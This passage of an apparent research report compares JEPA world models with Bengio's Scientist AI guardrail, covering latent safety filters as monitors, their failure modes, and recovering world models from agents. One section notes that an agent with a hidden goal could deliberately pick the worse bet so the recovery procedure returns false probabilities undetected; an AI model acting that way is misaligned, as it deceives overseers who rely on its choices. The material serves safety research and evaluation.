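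S-JEPA's posterior is also narrower than Bengio's. It describes what might fill the gap in one picture, according to one trained network, whereas Bengio's assigns probabilities to rival explanations of all the data. In the lake example, a model like S-JEPA might learn the fertiliser theory and correctly give the fish a 60% chance of dying if that theory is true, without taking the heat theory into account.

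*SJEPA* (2026), a different model despite the name, comes closer to what Bengio wants. It searches for equations that describe how a JEPA's representation changes over time. When several equations fit the data about equally well, its Bayesian version keeps them all and averages their predictions, much as Scientist AI averages over theories. But it treats the encoders as fixed, so it can't represent uncertainty about whether they left out something important.

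*VJEPA* (Huang, 2026) proposes a JEPA that predicts a distribution over future representations. Its extension, Bayesian JEPA, multiplies this prediction by a second distribution, which can describe either a physical law or a goal. Suppose the model predicts a 20% chance that a cup ends up on the tray and an 80% chance that it stays on the table, and a goal gives these outcomes weights of 0.9 and 0.1. The products are 0.18 and 0.08, so after normalising, the tray gets 69%. That number may help a planner find a way to get the cup onto the tray, but it is no longer a forecast of where the cup will go. A Scientist AI could use the extension with a physical law, but would have to exclude goals.

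Huang tested the models on a small simulated system with a "noisy TV", a distraction that varies a lot but is irrelevant to the rest of the system. The variational and Bayesian JEPAs filtered it out, while models that reconstructed the whole observation were overwhelmed by it. A planner benefits from ignoring the TV, but someone might ask a Scientist AI what was on it. *Var-JEPA* (2026) restores the link to the observations by training a JEPA to reconstruct them as well. This gives up some of the freedom from modeling every detail that LeCun wanted from a JEPA.

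### What LeJEPA's Gaussian constraint supplies

*LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) introduced SIGReg, the penalty that prevents collapse in LeWorldModel. SIGReg pushes the representations of a whole dataset towards an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same width in every direction. Balestriero and LeCun prove that this shape minimises the expected error on later tasks when those tasks are not known in advance.

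The constraint comes from probability theory, but it describes only how common each representation is in the whole dataset. The missing probabilities are those of the next scene given the current one, and the constraint doesn't determine them. For example, knowing that half of all cars turn left at a fork doesn't give the chance that a particular car will turn left when its right indicator is flashing. The constraint does give the representation a standard scale, since the values along every direction should have a standard deviation of 1, and this should make distances easier to compare between models.

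*LeJEPA Features Are Not Isotropic, and Should Not Be* (2026) found that even this scale is unreliable. Das and Chaudhari built batches of 256 representations that used only some of the 64 available dimensions, and adjusted them to minimize the SIGReg penalty. The statistical test behind the penalty accepted every batch that used 48 dimensions and 90% of those that used 32. Measuring along more random directions didn't help, though larger batches did. Representations from real LeJEPA training also used far fewer dimensions than they should have.

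They trace part of the problem to a conflict within the training objective. LeJEPA pulls together the representations of different crops of the same image. If ρ is the length of an image's representation and D measures how much the directions of its crops disagree, the image adds ρ²D to the error. Suppose a clear image has D = 1, an ambiguous one has D = 4, and one representation must have length 1 and the other length 2. The total error is 1 × 4 + 4 × 1 = 8 if the ambiguous image has the shorter representation, and 1 × 1 + 4 × 4 = 17 if the clear image does. Training therefore shortens the representations of ambiguous images, whereas in an isotropic Gaussian the length would be independent of the direction.

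Das and Chaudhari's alternative penalty, PolarReg, allows this dependence. It reached the accuracy of LeJEPA and its variants in 4.7 times fewer passes through the data. The length of a representation also worked as a confidence score that could pick out unfamiliar kinds of images without labels. A Scientist AI could use such a score as a warning that an image is unlike the training data. Using it as a probability would still require measuring how often the model misjudges images with each score.

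### Joining V-JEPA 2 to a language model

Even a well-calibrated distribution over representations would not contain any statements. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2's encoder to the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1, using a method from the earlier LLaVA models. A small network called a projector converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for words, at 288 vectors per frame. The language model then takes the video and the question as one sequence and generates an answer.

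The researchers first trained only the projector, on image captions. They then trained the full model to answer questions about images, and finally on video captions and questions about video. The training data contained 88.5 million image-text and video-text pairs.

The table compares the result with PerceptionLM, the best earlier model of this size, which learned from similar data.

| Test | PerceptionLM | V-JEPA 2 with Llama |
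|---|---|---|
| PerceptionTest (memory, abstraction, physics, meaning) | 82.7 | 84.0 |
| TempCompass (order and timing) | 72.7 | 76.9 |
| MVP (pairs of nearly identical videos) | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| TVBench | 63.5 | 60.6 |
| MVBench | 77.1 | 73.5 |

The PerceptionTest score was measured after extra training for that test. A more controlled experiment kept each encoder frozen and used the same language model and the same 18 million training pairs with each one. V-JEPA 2 averaged 52.3 across seven tests, compared with 49.1 for the best of three image encoders and 45.7 for another, DINOv2. Two of the three image encoders had been trained on images paired with text, whereas V-JEPA 2 was trained without text.

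A better goal-free encoder can improve question answering as well as robot control. When training was allowed to change the encoder, the average score rose from 51.7 to 52.3 as the encoder grew from 300 million to a billion parameters, and to 54.4 when the video's resolution was doubled as well.

The joined system reuses only V-JEPA 2's encoder, not its predictor, so any prediction of what will happen next has to come from the language model.

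That language model reintroduces imitation of human text, because Llama was first trained to continue text that people had written and later to reproduce captions and answers. Suppose that annotators had wrongly written "wolf" under 80% of the clips showing a certain breed of dog. A perfectly trained captioner would give "wolf" a probability of 80% for such a clip. The Predictor should give the statement "This animal is a wolf" a probability close to zero, and give 80% to a separate statement that an annotator would write "wolf". Producing a probability is therefore not enough, because the captioner's probability is for what an annotator would write and not for what the animal is.

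None of this comes from the encoder or the projector. A laboratory could keep the frozen encoder and replace Llama with a Predictor trained from random weights. The captions would become communication acts, such as "Annotator A described clip 17 as 'a wolf in snow'." This would require much more training than joining two finished models, because Llama had already been trained on language and the new Predictor would have to learn it from rewritten text. The July paper also requires statements in natural language, mathematics or code, and a list of 360,000 numbers is hard to interpret as any of these. The laboratory could feed the vectors in directly, which would preserve detail but make the system's reasoning harder to inspect. Or it could record a classifier's output, such as "Classifier C labelled clip 17 'pouring water'", which people can read but omits most of the scene.

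The encoder also discards information, and no later component can restore it. Suppose that it gives the same vector to clips of an open gas valve and a closed one, and that 10% of such valves are open. A well-trained Predictor would give a 10% probability that the valve is open every time. This estimate is calibrated but based on poor evidence, and a cautious guardrail could withhold approval in response. A Predictor that treated the vector as conclusive and gave a probability of 0% or 100% would be much worse.

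### Seeing oven gloves and putting them on

Bengio's guardrail has to estimate what would happen if someone released an answer or took an action. Learning which events go together isn't enough. Suppose a video collection has 100 kitchen scenes where the cook wears oven gloves and 100 where the cook doesn't. The dish is hot in 90 of the first group and 10 of the second. A model that fills in missing video can correctly learn that when the cook is wearing gloves, the dish has a 90% chance of being hot. But putting gloves on a cook doesn't heat the dish. If someone put gloves on every cook, the chance of a hot dish would be the overall rate of 50%.

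A model can still learn cause and effect from video in some cases. LeCun argues in his 2022 paper that a system could in principle learn the laws of motion by observation alone. A film of one ball striking another shows most of what determines the result. The gloves are misleading because the cook acts on the temperature of the dish, which the model may not see.

Action-conditioned training helps because its data include what the robot did and what happened next. How much it helps depends on how the actions were chosen. Most of DINO-WM's recordings show random movements. The scene did not influence the choice of movement, so the recordings work like a randomised experiment, and differences between the results of two movements are due to the movements.

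V-JEPA 2-AC learned from people who steered the arm purposefully. Its predictions about actions are reliable if the camera images and gripper readings include everything relevant that guided those people. Suppose the operators could see which cups were full, but the camera images didn't show this, and the operators lifted only the empty ones. The model would learn that lifting a cup never spills anything, and a planner that used it to lift whichever cup was nearest would soon cause a spill. Training on failed attempts, as Assran and colleagues did, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because the operators still chose what to attempt.

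V-JEPA 2-AC also accepts only a narrow range of actions, namely changes in seven numbers that describe a gripper. It cannot predict what would happen if a town banned fertiliser, or if a chatbot answered a question about a toxin. In the Predictor's notation, do(a) can stand for any action that a statement can describe, though the Predictor's estimates would be only as good as the evidence about such actions.

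### Parts that a Scientist AI could use unchanged

V-JEPA 2's frozen encoder is the easiest part to reuse, because its training loss did not depend on what its outputs would later cause. It would supply evidence to the Predictor, just as it supplies a description of the scene to the robot planner. The robot recordings are also useful without changes. A gripper's position before and after a movement is a direct measurement, which counts as a fact under the July paper's rules, and recordings of random movements would be especially good evidence about cause and effect.

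The action-conditioned predictor could work as a tool alongside the Predictor, but it couldn't replace it. Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to call tools besides the Predictor. The scaffold could run the JEPA on a proposed movement, apply a small classifier to the predicted representation, and pass the result to the Predictor as a statement such as "The simulator predicted that the cup would tip over." The Predictor would treat this as a report from an instrument with a known record.

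Suppose that 10% of such movements really tip the cup, and that the simulator predicts tipping in 80% of those cases and in 5% of the others. After a prediction of tipping, the probability is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.05) = 0.64

If the simulator predicts no tipping, the probability of tipping is about 2%. The JEPA's energies would not need to be probabilities, because the conversion would use the JEPA's record of successes and errors. A more accurate JEPA would make the Predictor's answers more informative. If false alarms fell from 5% to 1%, the probability of tipping after the simulator predicts it would rise from 64% to 90%.

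This arrangement depends on a record of the instrument's errors in similar situations. An instrument tested only on cups in a laboratory has no known error rate for a pan of boiling oil, so the Predictor would have to estimate one from whatever else it knew. The finished language model that Assran and colleagues attached to V-JEPA 2 could serve as a tool in the same way, with its answers recorded as things a language model wrote. Its weights could not become part of the Predictor, which has to start from random weights. Wiring a pretrained encoder directly into the Predictor would raise a similar difficulty, because Theorem 5.26 counts dangerous networks among random starting weights and the encoder's weights would no longer be random. Keeping the encoder outside, as an instrument whose readings the Predictor learns to interpret, would leave the network that the theorem describes unchanged.

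## World models built for control, used as monitors

Roboticists already use world models as monitors. A latent safety filter uses a world model to predict where a robot's next movement would lead, and checks whether the robot could still avoid a failure from there. If it couldn't, the filter replaces the movement with a safer one. The movements can come from any source, including a person with a remote control, so the filter uses a model developed for planning to monitor somebody else's decisions.

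### Stopping a spill before it starts

In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) built a filter to stop a Franka arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. A spill is hard to describe with equations but easy to recognise in a picture. The team trained a DINO-WM world model, with its frozen DINOv2 encoder, on 1,000 recordings of the arm moving at random, 150 of it lifting the bag safely and 150 of it spilling candy. They labelled the images that showed a spill and trained a small classifier on the encoder's output. The classifier gives each state z a margin ℓ(z), which is positive if the state looks safe and negative if it shows a failure.

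The classifier recognises a spill only once candy has fallen, which is too late. The filter therefore also estimates a value for each state:

V(z) = min{ℓ(z), max V(z′)}

Here z′ is the state the world model predicts after an action, and the maximum is over all the actions the robot could take. V is the worst margin the robot will meet from z onwards if it acts as safely as it can. A negative value means the robot will fail whatever it does. Control engineers call this Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis and usually do it with hand-written equations of motion.

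Suppose the arm is about to jerk the bag up by its closed end. The world model predicts that no candy will have fallen a moment later, so the margin is 0.8, but the bag will already be tipping. The next state has a value of −0.5 if the arm keeps pulling and −0.2 if it lowers the bag. V is the smaller of the margin and the better of these two values, so it is −0.2. A slower pull leads to a state with a margin of 0.9, from which the arm can reach a state with a value of 0.6, so V is 0.6. On the real robot, the filter allowed a movement only if V was above 0.3, so it would block the jerk and allow the slower pull.

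A state in this model has about 98,000 numbers, far too many to calculate V exactly. Nakamura and colleagues used reinforcement learning to approximate V and to train a safety policy that takes over when the filter blocks a movement. All of this training used only the world model's predictions, so the robot didn't have to spill more candy to learn.

They tested the filter with a policy trained on bad demonstrations, in which people had lifted the bag by the closed end with the opening sealed. Without the filter, this policy spilled candy in 11 of 15 attempts. With the filter, it spilled candy in four, and in three of those it spilled a single Skittle. A well-trained policy spilled one Skittle in 15 attempts both with and without the filter, so the filter didn't hinder it.

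In simulation, the robot had to lift a block from between two others without knocking them over. Across 50 trials, the failure rate fell from 36% to 20%. In one recording, V was already negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip, and they had fallen by step 28.

The same experiment included a filter closer to Bengio's guardrail, with a threshold on the estimated probability of harm. With a threshold of 10%, it had a failure rate of 28% and left 4% of the tasks unfinished. Lowering the threshold to 5% reduced failures only to 22% and left 70% of the tasks unfinished. The filter's probabilities came from reinforcement learning and may have been poorly calibrated, so the result isn't evidence against a well-trained Predictor. But it shows that when the estimates are rough, a stricter threshold can leave many more tasks unfinished for a small drop in failures.

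To build the filter, the team reused the DINOv2 encoder unchanged and followed DINO-WM's method, but they trained the predictor on their own recordings. They also had to add the labels, the classifier, the value function and the safety policy. They didn't test whether a world model that plans better also makes a better filter. The closest evidence comes from a simulated car that had to avoid an obstacle, a problem simple enough to solve exactly. The car was tested from 250 positions where it could still escape. A safety policy that learned from images kept it safe in 240 cases, and one that received the car's true position and the true equations of motion kept it safe in 246. When the world model's training data contained no right turns, the filter wrongly classified positions as unrecoverable if only a right turn could save the car.

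### Unfamiliar bags and unseen failures

Nakamura and colleagues trained the Skittles filter only with red bags on a wooden table. It still prevented spills when the bags were green or purple and when there was a black cloth on the table. It failed with bags of classic and peanut M&M's, which are stiffer. The researchers suggest that DINOv2 recognised the new bags as similar objects, but the predictor had never learned how a stiff bag moves. If so, more varied recordings of robots handling bags might have fixed the problem, but a better general encoder would not have.

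A world model can also make confident but wrong predictions about situations missing from its data. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) gives the example of a simulated car that drives into a forbidden area absent from the training recordings. The model predicted the car would jump to a safe place. A filter that relied on this prediction would let the car drive in.

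Their solution is to train several extra predictors on the same data and measure how much they disagree. Where there are plenty of recordings the predictors should agree, and where there are few they tend to differ. The new margin is

min{ℓ(z), κ(ε − u)}

where u is the disagreement, ε is the most the filter accepts, and κ is a scaling factor. Too much disagreement makes the margin negative, so the filter avoids unfamiliar situations in the same way as known failures. Seo and colleagues set ε with conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses recordings held back from training to limit how often the filter will mistake a familiar situation for an unfamiliar one.

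In the main simulated test, a robot had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three while keeping the top block on the bottom one. The table shows results from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Known failures and disagreement | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
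| Known failures and all uncertainty | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The last filter also reacted to ordinary noise, which more data would not remove. It had slightly fewer failures but finished fewer tasks than the robot with no filter. The disagreement filter was a better compromise, though it still replaced more than a third of the robot's actions. On a real arm playing Jenga, it also prevented more collapses than the plain filter when the researchers replayed 50 recordings in which the tower had fallen.

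Seo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee for the whole system. The predictors can agree and still be wrong, and the method assumes the robot starts in a safe and familiar state. *When World Models Lie* (2026) also addresses filters whose world models predict wrongly.

*Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that proving a robot safe in the model's representation doesn't prove it safe in reality, because the encoder may leave out something that matters for safety. The paper compares three ways to add safety labels. Engineers can train a classifier on top of a frozen world model, as Nakamura and colleagues did with the Skittles. They can train a separate encoder for safety and leave the world model unchanged. Or they can include the labels in the world model's training. The planner and the filter then share a representation that records danger,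 so work on the monitor also changes the agent.

### Prediction error as a sign of the impossible

A filter needs examples of failure, but a JEPA can flag some strange events without any labels, through the kind of surprise that Maes and colleagues measured in LeWorldModel:

surprise = ‖P(E(past)) − E(what followed)‖

where E is the encoder and P the predictor. Psychologists test infants in a similar way, by showing them possible and impossible events and measuring how long they look. *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025) applied the method to V-JEPA, the predecessor of V-JEPA 2. The researchers used its encoder and predictor as they were, without further training. In one kind of test, a ball rolls behind a screen in two otherwise identical videos and fails to reappear in one of them. If the model's surprise is 3.1 for one video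 and 4.0 for the other, it has in effect picked the second as impossible. As the title states, they concluded that training on natural video gives a model some understanding of intuitive physics.

Later benchmarks suggest that this understanding is limited. Meta released three with V-JEPA 2, on which people score 85% to 95%. The one closest to the V-JEPA test is IntPhys 2, which uses pairs of game-engine videos that are identical until something impossible happens in one of them. It covers four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through each other. In *IntPhys 2*, Bordes, Garrido and colleagues (2025) found that people were nearly perfect in its complex scenes, while most models scored about 50%, the same as guessing. The title of a 2025 opinion paper proposes one explanation: *Learning Intuitive Physics May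 Require More than Visual Data*.

The other two benchmarks test models that answer questions in words. Minimal Video Pairs asks the same question about two nearly identical videos with opposite answers, and a model earns credit only if it gets both right. Guessing between two answers would earn credit for 25% of the pairs. V-JEPA 2 joined to Llama scored 44.5%, which is well above guessing but far below human performance. The third benchmark, CausalVQA, asks about cause and effect. A guardrail has to answer questions about what might happen next and what could have happened instead. According to Meta, large models struggle with both, although they are increasingly good at saying what happened in a video.

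DINO-WM's results in the cube task showed that better planning doesn't always bring better detection. The robot planner built from V-JEPA 2 leaves out the predictor that produces the model's surprise signal.

The test is easier than monitoring because it uses pairs of videos. A monitor has only one stream of events, so it needs a threshold for surprise. That threshold is hard to set because a busy street might produce more surprise on an ordinary day than an empty corridor does when a ball vanishes. Surprise also comes after the event and measures how strange the event was, not how harmful. It would be low if a glass rolled off a table and broke, but high if the glass stopped harmlessly in mid-air. Surprise is therefore better suited to finding faked video, broken sensors, or situations that the world model doesn't cover.

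### From spilled candy to harms described in words

Bengio's guardrail has a much wider task than these monitors. It would have to judge whether a chatbot's replies could harm its users over months, or whether a recipe could help someone make a toxin. The filters deal with physical failures that soon become visible. Nakamura and colleagues trained the filter for the simulated car using predicted sequences that each covered just over a second.

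The filters also learn what counts as failure from labelled examples. This worked with 150 recorded spills, but nobody can collect 150 examples of a new kind of catastrophe. *AnySafe* (2025) makes the definition more flexible by letting the user supply a picture of something to avoid. The filter then treats every state that is similar enough to the picture as a failure. V-JEPA 2-AC similarly uses a photograph as a goal. This approach doesn't work for failures that a picture can't show, such as fraud.

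Training on labels also commits the filter to one reading of a rule, where a posterior could keep several. For example, if the rule is "don't spill", a movement might have a 90% chance of leaving a Skittle on the rim of the bag and a 5% chance of dropping one on the table. If the annotators labelled candy on the rim as safe, the filter would learn to allow the movement. A system that kept both readings might give a 60% probability to the stricter one, under which candy on the rim counts as a spill. Ignoring any overlap between the two outcomes, the chance of a spill is 95% under the stricter reading and 5% under the other, so the average is 0.6 × 95% + 0.4 × 5% = 59%. A cautious guardrail would block the movement. Seo and colleagues' extra predictors are a small step in this direction because they represent several possibilities for what will happen next, though not for what counts as harm.

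The value function V measures whether the robot could still avoid failure if the safety policy took over, while Bengio's guardrail estimates how likely harm is if the action goes ahead. A car that approaches a bend too fast may have a positive V because hard braking would save it, even though the driver is unlikely to brake. V is therefore a reliable warning only when the safety policy is connected and ready to act. A filter that can take over in this way is an agent under the definition used here, since it chooses actions to prevent an outcome.

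That safety policy is probably the most useful thing to reuse in the guardrail, because it would provide the cautious default that a guardrail for actions needs. The Predictor could also treat the filter's output as an instrument reading.

### Reading a world model out of an agent

The safety filters started from systems with an explicit world model. Many capable agents have no explicit model and map observations directly to actions. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that such an agent must still have learned a world model if it can achieve a wide enough range of goals. Their proof includes a procedure for recovering the model from the agent's choices, without access to its weights.

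The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probabilities P of moving from one state to another after each action don't change over time. The agent receives a goal, which can be a sequence of up to n subgoals or a choice between several such sequences, and chooses its actions without randomness. For every such goal, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

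The procedure recovers a probability by offering the agent two bets. Suppose a robot pulls a sticky drawer that opens 30% of the time. Its goal is either to raise its left arm and then open the drawer at most k times in ten pulls, or to raise its right arm and then open it more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the drawer opens, so its first movement shows which result it treats as more likely.

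| k | At most k openings | More than k openings | First movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 85% | Right arm |
| 2 | 38% | 62% | Right arm |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | Left arm |

The robot switches arms at k = 3. The procedure subtracts 0.5 from k and divides by the number of pulls, which gives (3 − 0.5)/10 = 25%. With 100 pulls, a perfect agent would switch at k = 30, giving an estimate of 29.5%. Repeating this for every state, action and result recovers the whole model.

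An imperfect agent may switch at the wrong point, but the error can't exceed

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

where P̂ is the estimate. Ten pulls make a goal with 21 subgoals, because each pull requires reaching the drawer and then getting a particular result, and the raised arm adds one. For the sticky drawer, a perfect agent's error is at most 14.5 percentage points with 21 subgoals and 4.6 with 201. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one, but does so for goals with 201 subgoals, has the same limit of 14.5 points. Long-range competence therefore requires an accurate model even in an agent that usually fails.

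Richens and colleagues also proved that the result doesn't extend to agents that care only about the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is best but not how likely that action is to work, so its choices place no bounds on any of the probabilities.

They tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 steps of random movement. The table shows the average error in the recovered probabilities.

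| Maximum goal depth | 500 steps of experience | 2,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.171 | 0.111 | 0.066 |
| 50 | 0.157 | 0.077 | 0.034 |
| 600 | 0.155 | 0.072 | 0.031 |

Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still worked when the agents did well on average. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) proves related results that require only good average performance. The first column shows that deeper goals help little when the agent has learned little, because the procedure recovers the agent's mistakes along with its knowledge.

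These agents had an explicit world model, but the procedure had no access to it. The experiment therefore confirms that the recovery works, but it doesn't show what the procedure would recover from an agent built without a model.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) later extended the theorem to agents that act partly at random, provided δ is below one half. With a δ of one half, an agent could toss a coin between the two bets and reveal nothing. The paper also showed that for deterministic agents, a much smaller set of goals is enough, each offering only two sequences, and that the error then shrinks faster.

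The extension to environments the agent can't fully see is less convincing, as Cifuentes acknowledges. The goals refer to true states, so an agent can achieve one without knowing it, and moving at random is an ideal strategy because there is no time limit. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, the agent might not need to know the underlying world at all.

### What a recovered model would lack

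If the theorem applies to real systems, people could recover a world model from an agent and use it without the agent's goals, and better agents would yield more accurate models. Richens and colleagues present this as a benefit for safety. Many safety proposals need an accurate model of the world, and agents may become capable in areas that people can't model.

The biggest gap for Bengio's purposes is rare events. If an action causes an injury once in 1,000 attempts, the error limit with 201 subgoals and a perfect agent is 0.3 percentage points, three times the injury's probability. The procedure would treat the injury as impossible, because 100 attempts would most likely produce none. Richens and colleagues confirm that an agent doesn't have to learn sufficiently unlikely transitions. A guardrail compares the log-odds of such events, so it needs errors that are small relative to their probability,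 and this bound doesn't guarantee that.

The recovered model also covers only what the agent's actions do. It contains no information about whether a forum user's recipe works unless the agent has goals that depend on it. It can also leave out some causal relationships. Richens and colleagues show that an agent can perform perfectly on its goals in one environment without knowing which of two simultaneous conditions causes the other. In the oven-glove example, such an agent might not know whether the heat explains the gloves or the gloves explain the heat.

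The procedure infers what the agent believes from its choices, without asking it, so the agent can mislead people through those choices but not through false statements. The theorem assumes that the agent pursues the goals it receives. An agent with a hidden goal might deliberately choose the worse bet, and the procedure would then return a false probability with no sign of error. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that behaviour alone can't reveal both an agent's goal and its model, because many combinations of the two would produce the same behaviour.

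The number of questions would also grow very quickly. The small test environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and result. For goals with 100 attempts, a search that halves the range of k each time needs about seven questions per combination, or about 14,000 in all. A robot's camera can produce too many different images for anyone to list, let alone ask about. Somebody would also have to build the capable agent before asking any questions, whereas Bengio wants a trustworthy world model to come first.

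## AMI Labs and LawZero: what each releases and who can reuse it

Meta has published V-JEPA 2's encoder, so anyone can reuse it, but LawZero has not released a Predictor. Publishing a component speeds up agent builders only if they would otherwise have had to wait for something as good.

### A nonprofit and a billion-dollar startup

Bengio launched LawZero in Montreal in June 2025. He wrote in *Introducing LawZero* that it would put safety before commercial imperatives. It would first build a guardrail for other people's agents, and later explore whether it could build safe agents on the same foundation.

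Reports of LawZero's starting budget differ, probably because they use different currencies. Be Giant puts it at $40 million, while Hemmadi (2025), in *Gates Foundation backs Bengio’s LawZero for AI safety research*, puts it at US$30 million, or about 40 million Canadian dollars. Waters (2025), in *Nonprofit LawZero to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI*, names the Skype engineer Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences, Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute among the donors. A Gates Foundation grant raised the total above US$35 million in August 2025.

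On 16 September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced much larger funding from governments, with Canada and Germany to provide up to 300 million Canadian dollars. According to *Yoshua Bengio’s LawZero receives $300 million backing from Canada and Germany* (2026), LawZero will open an office in Berlin and set up its own computing infrastructure in Canada with the data-centre companies Hypertec and 5C.

LeCun told Meta in November 2025 that he was leaving (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). His company, AMI Labs, is headquartered in Paris. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) reports that it raised $1.03 billion in March 2026 at a pre-money valuation of $3.5 billion. Its chief executive is Alexandre LeBrun, who co-founded the health-AI company Nabla. AMI Labs describes its product as action-conditioned world models that let agents plan "subject to safety guardrails", and lists factories,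 robots, wearable devices and healthcare among the uses.

AMI Labs had raised about 30 times as much as LawZero before LawZero's public funding. If LawZero receives the full amount of that funding, a little over US$200 million, the ratio falls to about four. NVIDIA supports both organizations. Sacra's *AMI Labs* lists NVIDIA as an investor in LeCun's company, and in July 2026 NVIDIA donated computing resources to LawZero, which plans to use them to train and evaluate parts of Scientist AI.

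Neither organisation seems to have a product yet. AMI Labs had about a dozen staff and nothing to sell in early June, and its home page lists no product. LawZero had about 40 people in July (Patriquin, 2026, *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*) and hadn't decided what it would eventually sell. Its vice-president, Catherine Saine, expected to start with a tool that attaches to existing models, and hoped to work with companies such as Cohere, a Canadian developer of language models. She also thought LawZero might one day offer an alternative to ChatGPT.

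### What people can download today

V-JEPA 2 belongs to Meta, LeCun's former employer, not to AMI Labs. Meta released the code and trained weights for commercial and research use. Most of the public code repository is under the MIT licence, which lets anyone copy, change and sell the software if they keep the copyright notice. The repository also includes the action-conditioned robot predictor, so anyone who wants a planner can use it without repeating either stage of training. The V-JEPA 2.1 weights also appear to have reached people outside the team that made them, since Fu and colleagues used that encoder in their robot experiments.

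The published method may be enough to reproduce a small model without the original weights. LeWorldModel takes a few hours to train on one graphics processor, so a student with suitable recordings could reproduce it. Fewer people could reproduce a Predictor as large as the leading language models, which Wiblin estimates would cost billions of dollars to train.

AMI Labs says it wants to work with industry and universities "via open publications and open source", but its home page offers no model or code. Researchers close to LeCun are still publishing. Tech Times describes two preprints from late May 2026, one with a proof about the JEPA approach and the other with the finding that current world models are brittle.

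Sacra, which researches companies for investors, expects AMI Labs to sell access to models on its own servers and a version, possibly open source, that customers can run themselves. It also expects the company to publish base models and charge for extras, including "safety layers". If that happens, people who use only the free base models could get the world model without the guardrails LeCun considers essential to a safe agent.

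LawZero publishes its methods in detail, as in the July 2026 paper, but it doesn't appear to have a policy on releasing models. Its *Research* page describes papers but no code or weights. In its job advertisements, LawZero calls for AI to be "a global public good" that people develop and use safely. That principle could support either publishing a Predictor or keeping it under control.

Bengio told Wiblin that control of very strong AI should not rest with one or two companies or governments, and he proposed a coalition of countries that would share the benefits. His funders also have an interest in control. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen "Canada's sovereign AI capacity", and "sovereign" usually implies that a country decides who can use the technology.

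### How goal-free research could speed up agents

Published methods are one way other companies could adopt Scientist AI. It differs from today's language models mainly in its training objective and data format, so a company could keep most of its existing methods but would have to write its own software to convert the data.

Bengio told Wiblin that a Scientist AI could reason better than current models, because a model that has learned what causes what should cope better with unfamiliar situations. If he is right, agent developers would have a reason to copy the method but little commercial reason to keep its restrictions. A developer could train a network to explain its data in the way Bengio proposes, then apply reinforcement learning with rewards for real-world results. This would break consequence-invariance but might preserve the better reasoning. GFlowNet objectives are a partial precedent,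 since researchers now use them to train language models with rewards.

Wiblin was sceptical, since companies would presumably be investing heavily in an approach that made their models more capable. Bengio replied that he hadn't yet published the mathematics, and that fierce competition keeps companies focused on small changes to their current methods. The mathematics has since appeared in the July paper, and companies might look beyond small changes if LawZero's experiments go well. LawZero plans to train small models from scratch with the new objective and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data. If the new models clearly perform better, that would be the best evidence yet for Scientist AI, and would also give agent developers their strongest reason to copy it.

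Trained weights can save agent builders even more work. Anyone who downloads V-JEPA 2's encoder doesn't have to pretrain it, and the weights of a large Predictor would save far more work.

### What agent builders would have had anyway

A release can speed people up by at most the time they would otherwise have waited for an equivalent. Suppose LawZero publishes a technique that an agent developer would have needed six months to find alone, but that another laboratory would have published two months later. LawZero's release then lets the developer finish its agent at most two months sooner, and no sooner if the developer ignores the technique.

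The wait for robots that plan with a world model is probably close to zero. AMI Labs exists to build such models and has more money than LawZero, and Meta has already released one. V-JEPA 2-AC, DINO-WM and LeWorldModel use no methods specific to Scientist AI.

Most current agents don't come from either programme. Their developers train a language model to predict text, improve it with reinforcement learning, and connect it to tools. This approach has far more resources behind it. Patriquin puts OpenAI's valuation in March 2026 at US$852 billion, more than 200 times that of AMI Labs. Text prediction is also the clearest case of training without an explicit goal being used to build agents.

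Two results from November 2026 make it harder to defend LeCun's claims that language models' method of generating the next element is a dead end for robotics and that these models can't predict the consequences of their actions. For *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026), the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis had general-purpose language models attempt ten tasks with a simulated humanoid. The best of them, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, succeeded in 61 of 100 test episodes. Google DeepMind announced a more specialised model in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). In a proof of concept, a humanoid robot running the company's models picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96% success.

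These two results show that a robotics company has a capable alternative to a JEPA, and certainly to a Predictor. But the JEPA trials used different robots and tasks and came from much smaller projects, so the results don't show that language models control robots better than JEPA planners do.

The argument is weaker for the part of LawZero's work that nobody else seems to be doing. A developer who wanted a large network that gives honest probabilities for arbitrary statements might have to wait years for another source. The more original Scientist AI turns out to be, the more its release could speed up agents that need such a network. Wiblin also mentions critics who fear Scientist AI will arrive too late to matter. If they are right, it will do little to accelerate agents or make them safer.

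### Releases that would change the balance

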